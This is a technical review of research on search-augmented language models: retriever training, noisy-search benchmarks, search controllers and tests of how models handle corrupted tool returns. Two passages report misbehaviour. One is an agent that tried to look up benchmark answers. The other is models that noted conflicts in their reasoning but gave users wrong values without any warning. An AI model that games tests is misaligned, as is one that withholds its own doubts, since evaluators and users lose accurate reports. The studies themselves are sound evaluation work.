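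Search-R1 and Search-E1 train the model and leave the retriever unchanged. In *Agentic-R*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained both, because a passage that resembles the query may still be useless. In their example, the question is who founded the honky-tonk (a country-music bar) at the center of John Travolta's third major role. With either retriever, the model first searched for "John Travolta third major acting role". The E5 retriever returned Travolta's biography, from which the model guessed the wrong film and then gave the wrong founder. Agentic-R returned the article on *Urban Cowboy*, which names the bar as Gilley's Club, and a second search found its founder, Mickey Gilley.

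To create training data, Liu and colleagues retrieve 20 candidate passages for each query the searching model writes. A larger language model rates how well each passage answers the query, from 0 to 100. The searching model then continues from each passage separately, to test whether it reaches the correct final answer. Passages that lead to a correct answer rank first, ordered by their relevance rating. The top passage becomes the positive example if it led to a correct answer and is rated at least 60. Lower-ranked passages are negative examples.

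Training then lowers

−log( exp(s(x, z⁺)) / Σ_z exp(s(x, z)) ),

where x is the original question together with the current query, z⁺ is the positive passage, the sum runs over the positive and negative passages, and s is the similarity of the vectors. This moves the query's vector toward the useful passage and away from the others. Liu and colleagues then train the searching model with the new retriever, collect its new queries and train the retriever again. Two rounds helped, and a third did not.

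The check on the final answer has the same weakness as Search-R1's reward. If the model already knows the answer, all 20 passages may appear to lead to it. The relevance rating helps in these cases, and the results suggest it is needed. After one round of training, the full method scored 42.3%, compared with 41.1% without the check on the final answer and 40.6% without the relevance rating.

After two rounds, the average over the same seven question sets was 45.0% with Agentic-R, compared with 41.8% with REPLUG, the next best retriever, and 41.7% with E5. This comparison favors Agentic-R because the searching model had trained with an earlier version of it. With two search models from other groups, which give a fairer measure of the gain, Agentic-R beat the next best retriever by 2.0 and 1.7 points. It also required about 10% fewer searches than REPLUG on HotpotQA and 15% fewer on TriviaQA.

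## SealQA and BrowseComp-Plus: noise in ordinary search results

Search-R1 learned to search a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Results from the open web are messier and can mislead a model even when nobody has planted false ones. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions that bring up such misleading results, and three of its questions serve as examples here.

Many passages share words with a question without answering it. One question is to find the smallest cube that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways. Most search results point to 1729, which is the smallest number with that property but isn't a cube. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no cube is the sum of two positive cubes, so the cube in the question doesn't exist.

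Other passages were once correct but are now out of date. Another question asks for the most recent award that the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won together. Most pages name the 2018 Turing Award, but the answer is the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. Some facts change within a day. *LiveSearch* (2026), a test of financial search, includes a question about the latest closing price of Beijing Automotive's shares, and the correct answer for September 14 was wrong on the next two dates.

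Sources also contradict one another. Some pages list the Canada–United States border as the world's longest, and others list the Kazakhstan–Russia border. The Canada–United States border is longer in total, but the stretch along Alaska is separate from the rest, so the Kazakhstan–Russia border is the longest continuous one.

Finally, a search can return more text than the model can use. LongSeal, a part of SealQA, puts one useful document among 12, 20 or 30 misleading ones. When the useful document came first, GPT-4o mini answered 24.0% of the questions correctly with 12 misleading documents and 3.9% with 30, even though nearly all the prompts fit into its context window. The accuracy of the newer GPT-4.1 mini fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%.

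### Questions chosen because search fails

SealQA, which appeared at ICLR in 2026, is a set of questions designed to bring up conflicting or unhelpful results in a search engine such as Google. Six researchers spent eight months writing the questions, at more than an hour each, and rewrote each one until several models failed it repeatedly. Seal-Hard has 254 questions. Seal-0, a subset of 111, contains only questions that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini versions of both and Llama 4 Scout failed in all of 10 to 15 attempts, with and without web access.

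| Model | Seal-0, no search (%) | Seal-0, search (%) | Seal-Hard, no search (%) | Seal-Hard, search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.3 | 43.2 | 37.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.3 | 41.4 | 16.9 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 22.4 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 11.4 |

The OpenAI models used ChatGPT's built-in search. For the other two models, the harness put Google results directly into the prompt. The scores of zero on Seal-0 follow from how Pham and colleagues selected the questions, so they aren't a finding about GPT-4.1.

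Search halved DeepSeek-R1's score on Seal-Hard. The model lost most on questions it could have answered from memory. Its score fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on facts that never change, but rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%, on fast-changing facts. Pham and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning models can be highly vulnerable to noise. However, Qwen3-235B, also a reasoning model, gained from the same kind of search. It answered few questions correctly without search, so its score had little room to fall, which may fully explain the difference. The search method also matters. GPT-4.1 scored 20.5% with built-in search but 14.6% with Google results in the prompt.

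Pham and colleagues also labeled each question by whether a search returns a mixture of right and wrong answers or no right answer. With search, GPT-5 scored 64.6% on the questions with mixed results and 62.7% on the others. Without search, it scored 38.9% and 36.4%. Pham and colleagues infer from gaps like the first that unhelpful results do more harm than conflicting ones, but because GPT-5 had a similar gap without search, the questions with unhelpful results may simply be harder.

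Longer reasoning did not reliably help. On Seal-0, OpenAI's o3 scored 11.7% at low effort, 17.1% at medium and 14.4% at high, while o4-mini fell from 6.3% to 5.4% to 4.5%. Pham and colleagues suspect that a long chain of thought amplifies misleading evidence. In one trace, o4-mini was asked to name the only female artist to top Spotify's list of most-streamed artists in three consecutive years. It correctly stated that no woman had topped the list, then reinterpreted the question as referring to a list of female artists and settled on Taylor Swift. The scores are weaker evidence than this trace, since o4-mini answered only one fewer question correctly at each higher effort level.

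Noise explains only part of the difficulty. When the models received just the documents that support the answer, GPT-4.1 scored only 48.0% and DeepSeek-R1 49.2%. Five graduate-level researchers, who could use Google and had up to 15 minutes per question, averaged only 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions, and the best scored 64.0%.

*Glasseek* (2026), an October study of search agents (models that search many times before they answer), reports the newest Seal-0 scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads with 61.3%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 51.5%, the study's own 9-billion-parameter model with 50.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 with 47.7% and GPT-5.2 with 42.3%. The ranking is rough because some scores come from the developers' own harnesses, and the closed models have since had successors. Public test questions can also leak. Without safeguards, the open agent Agents-A1 tried to open pages with benchmark material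 in 11.2% of its attempts, and blocking those pages lowered its accuracy from 63.4% to 58.3%. *LiveSearch* has scores for more recent models. With web search alone, Claude Opus 5 answered 76.2% of its financial questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra answered 74.5%.

### Changing only the retriever

With a live search engine, it is hard to tell whether the model or the retriever caused a wrong answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a fixed document collection. Chen and colleagues started from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require long searches, and had o3 look for web pages supporting each clue in a question. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages, which left 830 questions. To add distractors, Chen and colleagues split each question into about seven simpler queries and collected Google's results for those. The collection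 has 100,195 documents, with an average of about six evidence documents and 76 distractors per question.

Each search returns the first 512 tokens of the five top-ranked documents. Chen and colleagues compared the keyword method BM25 with the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

| Model | Accuracy, BM25 (%) | Accuracy, embedding (%) | Searches, BM25 | Searches, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 23.2 | 21.7 |
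| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.7 | 42.9 | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Search-R1, 32 billion | 3.9 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The better retriever raised GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points and reduced its searches by 1.5 per question. It also raised the share of GPT-4.1's cited documents that contained verified evidence from 37.0% to 58.5%. With BM25, the weaker retriever, GPT-4.1's stated confidence hardly reflected how poor its evidence was. Its calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, was 69 points, and since it was right only 14.6% of the time, nearly all of that error must be overconfidence.

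More reasoning effort did little on Seal-0 but helped a great deal on BrowseComp-Plus. With the embedding retriever, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 13.4% at low effort to 34.6% at high effort, and its searches rose from about 2 to 24 per question. More effort evidently helps when it leads to more searching and there is still relevant material to find.

When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the verified documents at once, it answered 93.5% of BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. The equivalent figure on SealQA was 48.0%. BrowseComp-Plus mostly tests whether a model can find documents, while SealQA also tests how well it interprets them. A better retriever returns fewer irrelevant passages, but if two relevant sources disagree, both rank high, and their similarity to the query is no reason to believe either one.

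The collection's small size may exaggerate the retriever's effect. Chen and colleagues added 9.7 million web documents, retested two of the weaker models, and concluded that the ranking of the retrievers holds. The embedding retriever did still beat BM25, but its lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7 for Qwen3-32B and from 6.5 to 3.6 for Search-R1.

The test also assumes that models can't answer from memory. *DeepStress* (2026) supports this for GPT-5 mini, which answered at most 2% of the questions without search. But *Glasseek* reports that GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the original BrowseComp questions without search. A model that can already produce a likely answer can use search just to confirm it.

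### Searching with the reasoning as well as the query

A query from the middle of a long search may make sense only with what came before it. In an example from *AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the task is to identify the Swedish musician Otto Knows from clues about an award, a home country and a famous track produced in the back room of a small studio. The eighth query was "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", and an ordinary embedding retriever returned pages about video game studios. The model's reasoning just before the query was much clearer. The model was looking for a composer, had already identified the award as a Grammy, and guessed that the style was progressive house.

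AgentIR is an embedding retriever that searches with the agent's current reasoning and query joined into one text. To train it, Chen and colleagues ran an agent on questions with known answers and known supporting documents. For each query, a language model that could see the correct answer ranked the supporting documents together with 50 retrieved ones. The top document became the positive example and the bottom seven became the negative ones. The training was the same kind as in Agentic-R. The researchers kept only successful attempts, which gave them 5,238 examples.

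The table shows the results on BrowseComp-Plus with Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open search agent. All versions start from the same 4-billion-parameter embedding model.

| Text the retriever receives | Trained on the new examples | Accuracy (%) | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | No | 48.7 | 31.0 |
| Query and current reasoning | No | 55.5 | 29.2 |
| Query | Yes | 59.4 | 28.0 |
| Query and current reasoning (AgentIR) | Yes | 66.3 | 25.9 |
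| All queries and all reasoning so far | Yes | 63.1 | 26.5 |
| Recent queries, reasoning and documents | Yes | 60.0 | 27.2 |

The reasoning and the training each help. AgentIR also improved two other agents by 14 and 19 points without further training. Agentic-R reached 44.7% with Tongyi-DeepResearch, less than the untrained model, probably because it uses an older embedding model and was trained on questions that need about two searches.

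Older reasoning made the results worse because it contained abandoned guesses. Before reaching Otto Knows, the model had considered Finland, Austria and a composer named Jesper Kyd. Its most recent reasoning repeated the confirmed facts and left out the failed candidates.

But the current reasoning can also be wrong. If the model had guessed the wrong style of music, the extra text would presumably have led the retriever to documents that fit the mistake. AgentIR also needs access to the reasoning, which some companies hide.

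### Parallel queries and an explicit merge

Another response to noisy results is to depend less on any single query. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (Liu, Mao et al., 2026) presents MultiSearch, in which the model writes three queries at every step. The queries may rephrase the question, broaden it or split it into parts. The harness runs them in parallel, fetches three passages for each and removes duplicates. The model then writes the relevant information into a separate "merge" block before reasoning further.

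The reward is the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, plus 0.1 if the model averages more than two queries per step and another 0.1 if a merge block contains the reference answer. Both bonuses require an answer with at least some overlap, so the model can't get them for searching alone.

On the seven question sets from the Search-R1 experiments, a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model averaged 41.6% with MultiSearch and 33.6% with Search-R1. MultiSearch led AutoRefine, an earlier method in which the model also condenses what it retrieves, by only about two points. Without the bonus for merging, MultiSearch's average fell to 40.4%. Liu and colleagues found that the merge blocks had a higher ratio of useful to useless text than the raw passages, and that the model needed fewer search steps with MultiSearch than with Search-R1. Each MultiSearch step contains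 three queries, though, so the total number of queries may not be lower.

The model writes the merge block, and the bonus checks only whether the reference answer appears in it, so an answer written from memory also earns the bonus. The model can also leave out a source that disagrees, and a reader who sees only the merge block would not know that the sources conflicted.

### Controlling how much text the model takes in

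Short excerpts save space but may omit the answer. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents on BrowseComp-Plus, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Opening every result isn't practical, since documents average about 5,200 words and five per search would add up to more than half a million words after 20 searches.

Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, trained a model to choose what to read. Their method, DeepControl, first shows only the title and opening sentence of each passage, and the model can then expand the ones it wants. During training, a controller scores each search as

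U = ρ · novelty + (1 − ρ) · effectiveness,

where novelty measures how much the retrieved text adds to what the model already has, effectiveness measures how much it helps with the task, and ρ sets the balance. If U stays low for several searches in a row, the controller inserts a message telling the model to stop searching. If recent searches were useful but the model still gives the correct answer a low score, the controller tells it to search once more. These messages become rarer as training goes on, and the finished model works without them.

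The average over the seven question sets was 47.9% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 41.1% with a 3-billion-parameter one. Xiong and colleagues report gains of 9.4 and 8.6 points over Search-R1 with instruction-tuned starting models. Search-R1 does better when it starts from the 7-billion-parameter base model, and the lead over that version is 4.7 points.

Selective expansion and the stop and continue messages both seem to matter. The smaller model's scores on the individual sets average 35.0% without selective expansion and 37.4% without the messages. The paper reports these averages as 36.4% and 38.0%, which don't match the individual scores it lists, so the exact contributions are uncertain.

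Other results suggest that control over text matters most in long searches and large collections. *Glasseek*'s harness summarizes the accumulated text when it grows too long. Adding this summarization to reinforcement learning raised the 9-billion-parameter model's BrowseComp score from 47.0% to 55.0%, but its Seal-0 score only from 41.4% to 42.3%. *CORE* (2026) searches coarsely first and then in more detail. With GPT-5.4, its lead grew from 3.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus to 12.3 on a collection of 553 million documents.

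A title and opening sentence may not show that a passage is out of date. The emphasis on novelty is also a drawback when sources conflict. A second, independent page that confirms the first scores low because it adds little new text, even though a careful reader would look for that confirmation.

### Detecting a search that has stalled

In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) tracked the progress of seven search agents by asking for a provisional answer at each step. They asked in a side branch so that the question did not affect the main search. On BrowseComp-Plus, most of the agents came close to their final accuracy after several steps but kept searching, mostly retrieving documents they had already seen. One agent answered after 23 steps although the answer had been available at step 8.

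Their controller, RAAC, watches four signals:

- Novelty is the share of retrieved documents that are new. If a search returns five documents and the agent has seen four of them, novelty is 0.2.
- Coverage is the share of the question's criteria that the evidence satisfies, with half credit for partial evidence. With two of four criteria satisfied and one half satisfied, it is 0.625.
- Diversity is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the current query and the previous one, so it is near 0 when the agent repeats itself.
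- Similarity to the original question warns of a search that has drifted off the topic.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses these signals to decide whether the agent should continue, stop and answer, or change direction. If it decides on a change of direction, the model is called again to critique the search so far and write a substantially different query.

On BrowseComp-Plus, RAAC raised accuracy by about 3 points on average and saved 14 searches per question. Tongyi-DeepResearch gained the most, rising from 37.9% to 47.9% while its searches fell from 77.8 to 33.6. That gain may partly reflect a weak baseline, because in the AgentIR experiments the same agent, with the same embedding model and no controller, scored 48.7% in 31 searches. Part of the benefit could also come from Sonnet 4.5 helping weaker models, though the two agents that already ran on Sonnet 4.5 still gained 3.4 and 3.5 points.

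Stopping early can make an agent miss relevant documents. Among the BrowseComp-Plus questions where RAAC stopped the agent, the agent found fewer relevant documents than without the controller in 18% of cases, though it found more in 35%. On NeuCLIR, another collection, one agent's searches fell by half and the share of relevant documents it found dropped from 52.1% to 42.5%. Coverage helped only on BrowseComp-Plus, which comes with criteria written by people. On the other two collections, where a language model had to write the criteria, Soudani and colleagues got better results without coverage.

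None of the four signals measures whether a document is correct. An agent that keeps finding the same few outdated pages would show low novelty and high coverage, and the controller would probably prompt it to stop and give the outdated answer.

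## Corrupted tool returns: a test of fourteen models

In SealQA, the misleading pages came from the open web, and each search could return a different mix of correct and incorrect information. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) at Seoul National University inserted the errors themselves. They gave 14 models three tools, altered only the part of each return that held the answer, and checked whether the error appeared in the final answer.

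### The tools and the planted errors

The 418 web search questions came from FreshQA, a set that sorts facts by how quickly they change. The models wrote their own queries, and another model rewrote the results so that a false value fitted the surrounding text. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible error was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The unrelated error was "11", the answer to a different question, and the invented error was the name "Teslan Fengrave".

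**Sub-agent.** A sub-agent is a second language model that does part of the task and reports back. This one summarized scientific papers and novels, and the main model never saw the originals. A plausible error replaced one central claim in the summary. For example, one paper introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models. The altered summary said the Transformer used convolution instead of attention.

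**Code interpreter.** The models had to solve 300 one-operation arithmetic problems, and the harness changed every number that their programs printed. It multiplied or divided the number by r = 1 + p/100 and, in half of the problems, also reversed its sign. For example, if a program prints 200, p is 50 and the harness divides without reversing the sign, the model receives 200/1.5 = 133.333. Plausible errors had p between 1 and 100, with about half below 10. The same change applied to every call for a problem, so running the program again gave the same wrong number. But a program that printed 1 would have exposed the fault, because in this example it would have returned 0.667.

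The adoption rate is the share of cases in which a model puts planted content into its final answer after a tool returns it. The override rate is the adoption rate on items that the model answers correctly without the tool, here in at least two of three attempts. If a model reads planted values on 100 questions and repeats 60 of them, its adoption rate is 60%. If it can answer 40 of those questions without the tool and repeats the planted value on 10 of the 40, its override rate is 25%.

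### How often the errors reached the answer

The table shows the averages over the 14 models for plausible errors.

| Tool | Correct without the tool (%) | Adoption rate (%) | Override rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code interpreter | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

The figure for code combines errors that the models adopted at very different rates. They adopted 56.3% of the wrong numbers that kept the correct sign, but only 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. They also adopted 13.0% of the errors in additions and 57.1% of those in logarithms, presumably because a model can easily check a sum in text.

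The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Model | Search, adoption (%) | Sub-agent, adoption (%) | Code, adoption (%) | Arithmetic correct without the tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 41.1 | 36.4 | 8.3 | 94.0 |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 67.7 | 49.9 | 4.9 | 93.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0 | 22.5 | 20.4 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.4 | 49.0 | 48.4 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 72.0 | 23.9 | 48.8 | 93.1 |
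| GPT-5.4 nano | 83.4 | 40.5 | 60.4 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 81.9 | 42.2 | 52.2 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 63.1 | 32.5 | 39.4 | 87.6 |

A model that resists one tool's errors may still accept another's. Muse Glimmer rejected nearly all the wrong numbers but repeated two thirds of the false search results. Skill at the task doesn't guarantee resistance either. GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.7 Flash are about equally good at the arithmetic, yet GPT-5.4 nano adopted seven times as many errors. The Thinking version of Qwen3-30B did better than the ordinary version with all three tools.

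Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller search test, with 90 questions, on four larger models. Adoption rates were 48.9% for Grok 4.6, 49.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 52.0% for GPT-5.4 and 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. Override rates ranged from 33.3% to 40.0%, but they are based on few questions, and the 95% interval for Sonnet 5 runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. *When Tools Lie* (2026) also found, in a small mathematics test, that false tool results can mislead stronger models. They reduced accuracy from 100% to 72.4% for a Claude Haiku model and to 81.5% for a Claude Sonnet model, each with fewer than 30 graded attempts.

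Errors compound when a task needs two tools. In one set of 54 tasks, six models had to find a literary fact, look up its value in a supplied table, and calculate with that value. They solved 98.4% of the tasks when search and code returned correct results, and 19.8% when both were corrupted. They adopted 62.6% of the false facts and 52.7% of the false calculations. If the two kinds of error were independent, a model would avoid both in about 18% of the tasks (0.374 × 0.473), close to the actual 19.8%. With a sub-agent in place of search, corruption lowered the score from 98.8% to 26.2%.

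The highest rates came from questions about long stories that only the sub-agent had read. Seven models adopted 94.7% of its false claims, with an override rate of 91.9%. This override rate means less than the others because many of the correct answers the models gave up must have been guesses. The questions had four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the models chose correctly 40.3% of the time without the sub-agent's report. On GSM-Hard's word problems, where a model can do the work itself, the override rate was 21.4%.

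### Doubts that the user never sees

A model that repeats a wrong value may have missed the error, or noticed it and repeated the value anyway. To find out which, Yang and colleagues had another model read the reasoning just before the final answer.

Qwen3-30B-Thinking adopted a plausible wrong number in 355 attempts at the arithmetic problems. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 of these attempts and contained the correct value in 259, but none of the final answers included a warning to the user. The larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking adopted a wrong number in 173 attempts. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 166 of them and contained the correct value in 111, and 12 of the final answers included a warning.

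These counts are on the high side because "conflict" includes remarks about rounding and formatting, and a model can write down the correct value and then reject it. Still, in most of these attempts the trace contained the correct number and the model gave the user a different one. A conflict appeared in only 4% and 14% of such attempts by the two GPT-5.4 models, but OpenAI releases only a summary of their reasoning, which may omit doubts.

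Across search and code, 4.2% of the answers that contained planted content came with a warning. Most of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which warned the user in about half of its search cases. Without that model, the figure is 1.5%.

Models are much more likely to notice a fault when the tool returns an error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and tested six models. The models flagged a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error message, such as a timeout, and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also flagged a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so a wrong value raised the rate by only 32 points. The reasoning models noticed fewer faults than ordinary models from the same families. However, Kraishan counted only what the models wrote,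 and Qwen's traces show that a model may express a doubt in its reasoning but not in its answer.

### When deferring to a tool is sensible

High adoption rates show that models trust their tools, but whether they trust them too much depends on how much trust the tools deserve. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a standard for people who receive advice from an AI system, and it applies equally well to models that receive tool returns. It defines reliance as the probability of following advice that differs from one's own answer. Someone relies too much only if that probability is higher than it would be for an ideal decision-maker with the same information, so following one piece of wrong advice doesn't prove overreliance.

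Suppose a model alone is right with probability m and a tool with probability t, independently of each other, and their answers differ. The odds that the tool is the one that is right are

t(1 − m) / (m(1 − t)),

which exceeds 1 whenever t is greater than m. If the model is right 90% of the time and the tool 99%, the odds are 0.099 to 0.009, or 11 to 1. The model should follow the tool every time they disagree. In an experiment where every return is false, this sensible policy produces an adoption rate of 100%, and an override rate of 100% too.

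The models' acceptance of small errors in the arithmetic test is weak evidence of overreliance, because a working interpreter almost never miscalculates, whereas the models got about 15% of the problems wrong on their own. The prompt also told them to use the tool. When six of the models received the same wrong numbers from the user instead, they adopted only 1.8% of them, compared with 40.2% from the interpreter. Some gap is reasonable, because a user's arithmetic deserves less trust than Python's. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool at all.

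The evidence of overreliance is stronger for search. If a model is 98% sure of a fact and search results are right 90% of the time, the formula favors the model's memory by more than 5 to 1. A model that weighed the two would keep its answer most often on facts that never change, because its memory of them can't be out of date. Yet the override rate was 53.9% for facts that never change and 56.1% for fast-changing ones. All 14 models knew without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading altered search results, several answered Albert II, a monkey whose flight never reached orbit.

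In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) tested four small instruction-tuned models with both correct and false returns and found the same indifference to whether the tool was right. When a model's own answer was wrong and the tool's was right, the models followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases. When the model was right and the tool wrong, they kept their own answer in only 6.5% to 17.1%. Two annotators read 120 responses to false returns and found none that mentioned the disagreement.

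Adopting the absurd errors is harder to excuse. However reliable the search engine is, "11" is not a plausible name for a chancellor, but the models adopted 12.6% of the unrelated answers. They also adopted 24.5% of the large calculation errors, which at least doubled the correct number or cut it to less than half, and which a rough estimate would have exposed. They adopted 36.9% of the invented answers, but this is easier to excuse because an unfamiliar name such as Teslan Fengrave could belong to someone who took office recently.

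Failing to mention doubts is the clearest fault, because it is a fault however reliable the tool is. A model that follows the interpreter can still add, in one sentence, that its own calculation gave a different result, so the user can check.

Tests with planted errors also don't show how models handle the mistakes that tools make on their own. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave a model a small neural network that predicts the subject of a research paper from its citations. The network was right for 30% to 71% of the papers, depending on the group, and the model repeated its prediction in 97.6% to 99.2% of cases. Following the network was mostly sensible, since the model was less accurate on its own in every group. The tool also offered a score that flags doubtful predictions, but in 83% of cases the model made a single call and never retrieved the score.

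For tools that analyze images, *ToolGate* (2026) reports a much lower figure. A wrong return overturned a correct answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%), perhaps because the model could also see the image. The figure is rough, because two rounds of automatic labeling disagreed on about a third of the cases. Models can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a correct return, as *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) found in mathematics.

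### When a tool is worse than none

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, published in June 2026, Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested whether a model with a corrupted tool would do better with no information at all. They kept the prompt, the tools and the number of steps the same and changed only whether the tools returned correct information, no information or misleading information. The misleading search results were paragraphs on other subjects connected with the question. The corrupted calculator's answers were off by roughly 10%.

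| Task | Model | Correct returns | No information | Misleading returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (word overlap) | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA (word overlap) | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, checking claims (% correct) | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| GSM8K with calculator (% correct) | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

Misleading returns were worse than none in every row. These figures also show how unreliable a tool can be before it stops being worth having. Suppose a share c of the questions get only misleading returns and the rest only correct ones. For Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, the tool breaks even when

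44.8(1 − c) + 4.7c = 22.3,

which gives c = 0.56. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 0.21. The stronger model knows more without the tool, so it has less to gain from a good one and far more to lose from a bad one. Few real search engines mislead on a fifth of all questions, but on a selection like SealQA's they may.

Believing false text probably explains only part of the low scores. When the returns were misleading, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 allowed steps, so in many attempts it may have kept searching and never answered.

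A single error did much less damage. When only the first search misled Qwen2.5-7B and later ones worked, it scored 39.1, well above the 22.3 it reached with no information. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) found a similar pattern in data-analysis agents. Corrupted returns lowered their success by 26 to 39 points. Retrying helped if the error occurred once, but if it came back each time, agents could check the result and still adopt the wrong answer.

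### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested three such instructions on six models. "Compare" told the model to weigh the tool's return against its own knowledge, "verify" told it to run a different check if the two conflicted, and "disclose" told it to report any conflict to the user.

| Tool | Measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
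|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Adoption of false returns (%) | 75.4 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Search | Accuracy with correct returns (%) | 94.2 | 90.9 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
| Sub-agent | Adoption of false returns (%) | 39.0 | 29.3 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Sub-agent | Accuracy with correct returns (%) | 68.1 | 63.7 | 69.9 | 66.4 |
| Code | Adoption of false returns (%) | 40.2 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 38.6 |
| Code | Accuracy with correct returns (%) | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

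"Verify" offers the best balance, since it reduced adoption with every tool without noticeably lowering accuracy. Its effect varied widely, though. It cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption rate from 60.4% to 31.3% with code, but the same model's rate rose slightly with search.

The "compare" instruction lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct search results from 90.7% to 71.5%. On questions where the models encountered the planted value both with and without the instruction, it reduced adoption of that value by only 5.3 points on average, and it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the results were correct. Even if every avoided error became a right answer, the instruction would improve overall accuracy only if more than 38% of searches returned a false answer.

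More general warnings did little. Kraishan told two models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, and they noticed wrong values 59.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% without the instruction. Zhang and colleagues warned models that tool feedback might be unreliable, which raised HotpotQA scores by 1 to 6 points when 30% to 70% of returns were corrupted.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a filter in the harness that ran each search twice and withheld the results if they differed too much. With Qwen2.5-7B, the filter let no corrupted result through, but the score rose by at most 5.9 points. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with the filter. When the filter withholds the results, the model has only its own knowledge to use. At the highest level of corruption, the filter raised Qwen's success rate by 27 points on questions that the model could answer from memory and lowered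 it by about one point on the rest.

Providers of search tools could label their results. When the prompt told models to consider the labels, labeling results "low" reliability reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, while labeling them "high" left it nearly unchanged at 74.9%. Naming a source, such as Wikipedia or X, changed adoption by 3 to 4 percentage points. A label helps only if the provider can tell which results are unreliable, and a provider that knew a result was false would do better to remove it.

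Yang and colleagues also tried training models to resist false returns, with little success. They fine-tuned three models on successful traces, including 64 in which a model had resisted a false return. For GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy with correct returns fell from 94.5% to 85.6%, and adoption of false returns rose from 68.8% to 78.6%. Direct preference optimization did better. It trained the models to prefer responses that resisted a false return over responses that adopted it, and it lowered adoption in all three by 1 to 5 points. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers reduced adoption in only one of the three. The training sets had at most a few hundred questions or traces, so larger ones might work.

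Varlamov and colleagues' fine-tuning worked better on some models than on others. After training, Gemma 2 9B kept its right answers 17 points more often and also followed correct tools more often. Mistral 7B, given the same training, kept its right answers 42 points more often but followed correct tools 28 points less often, so it had mostly learned to distrust tools in general.

The last remedy works on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. Yang and colleagues compared cases in which a model accepted a correct number with cases in which it accepted a false one. A simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly in three models, using the activations after the first tool return. The activations apparently contained information that something was wrong even when the model's answer did not reflect it, although the classifier may have relied on something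 superficial, such as unusual decimal places.

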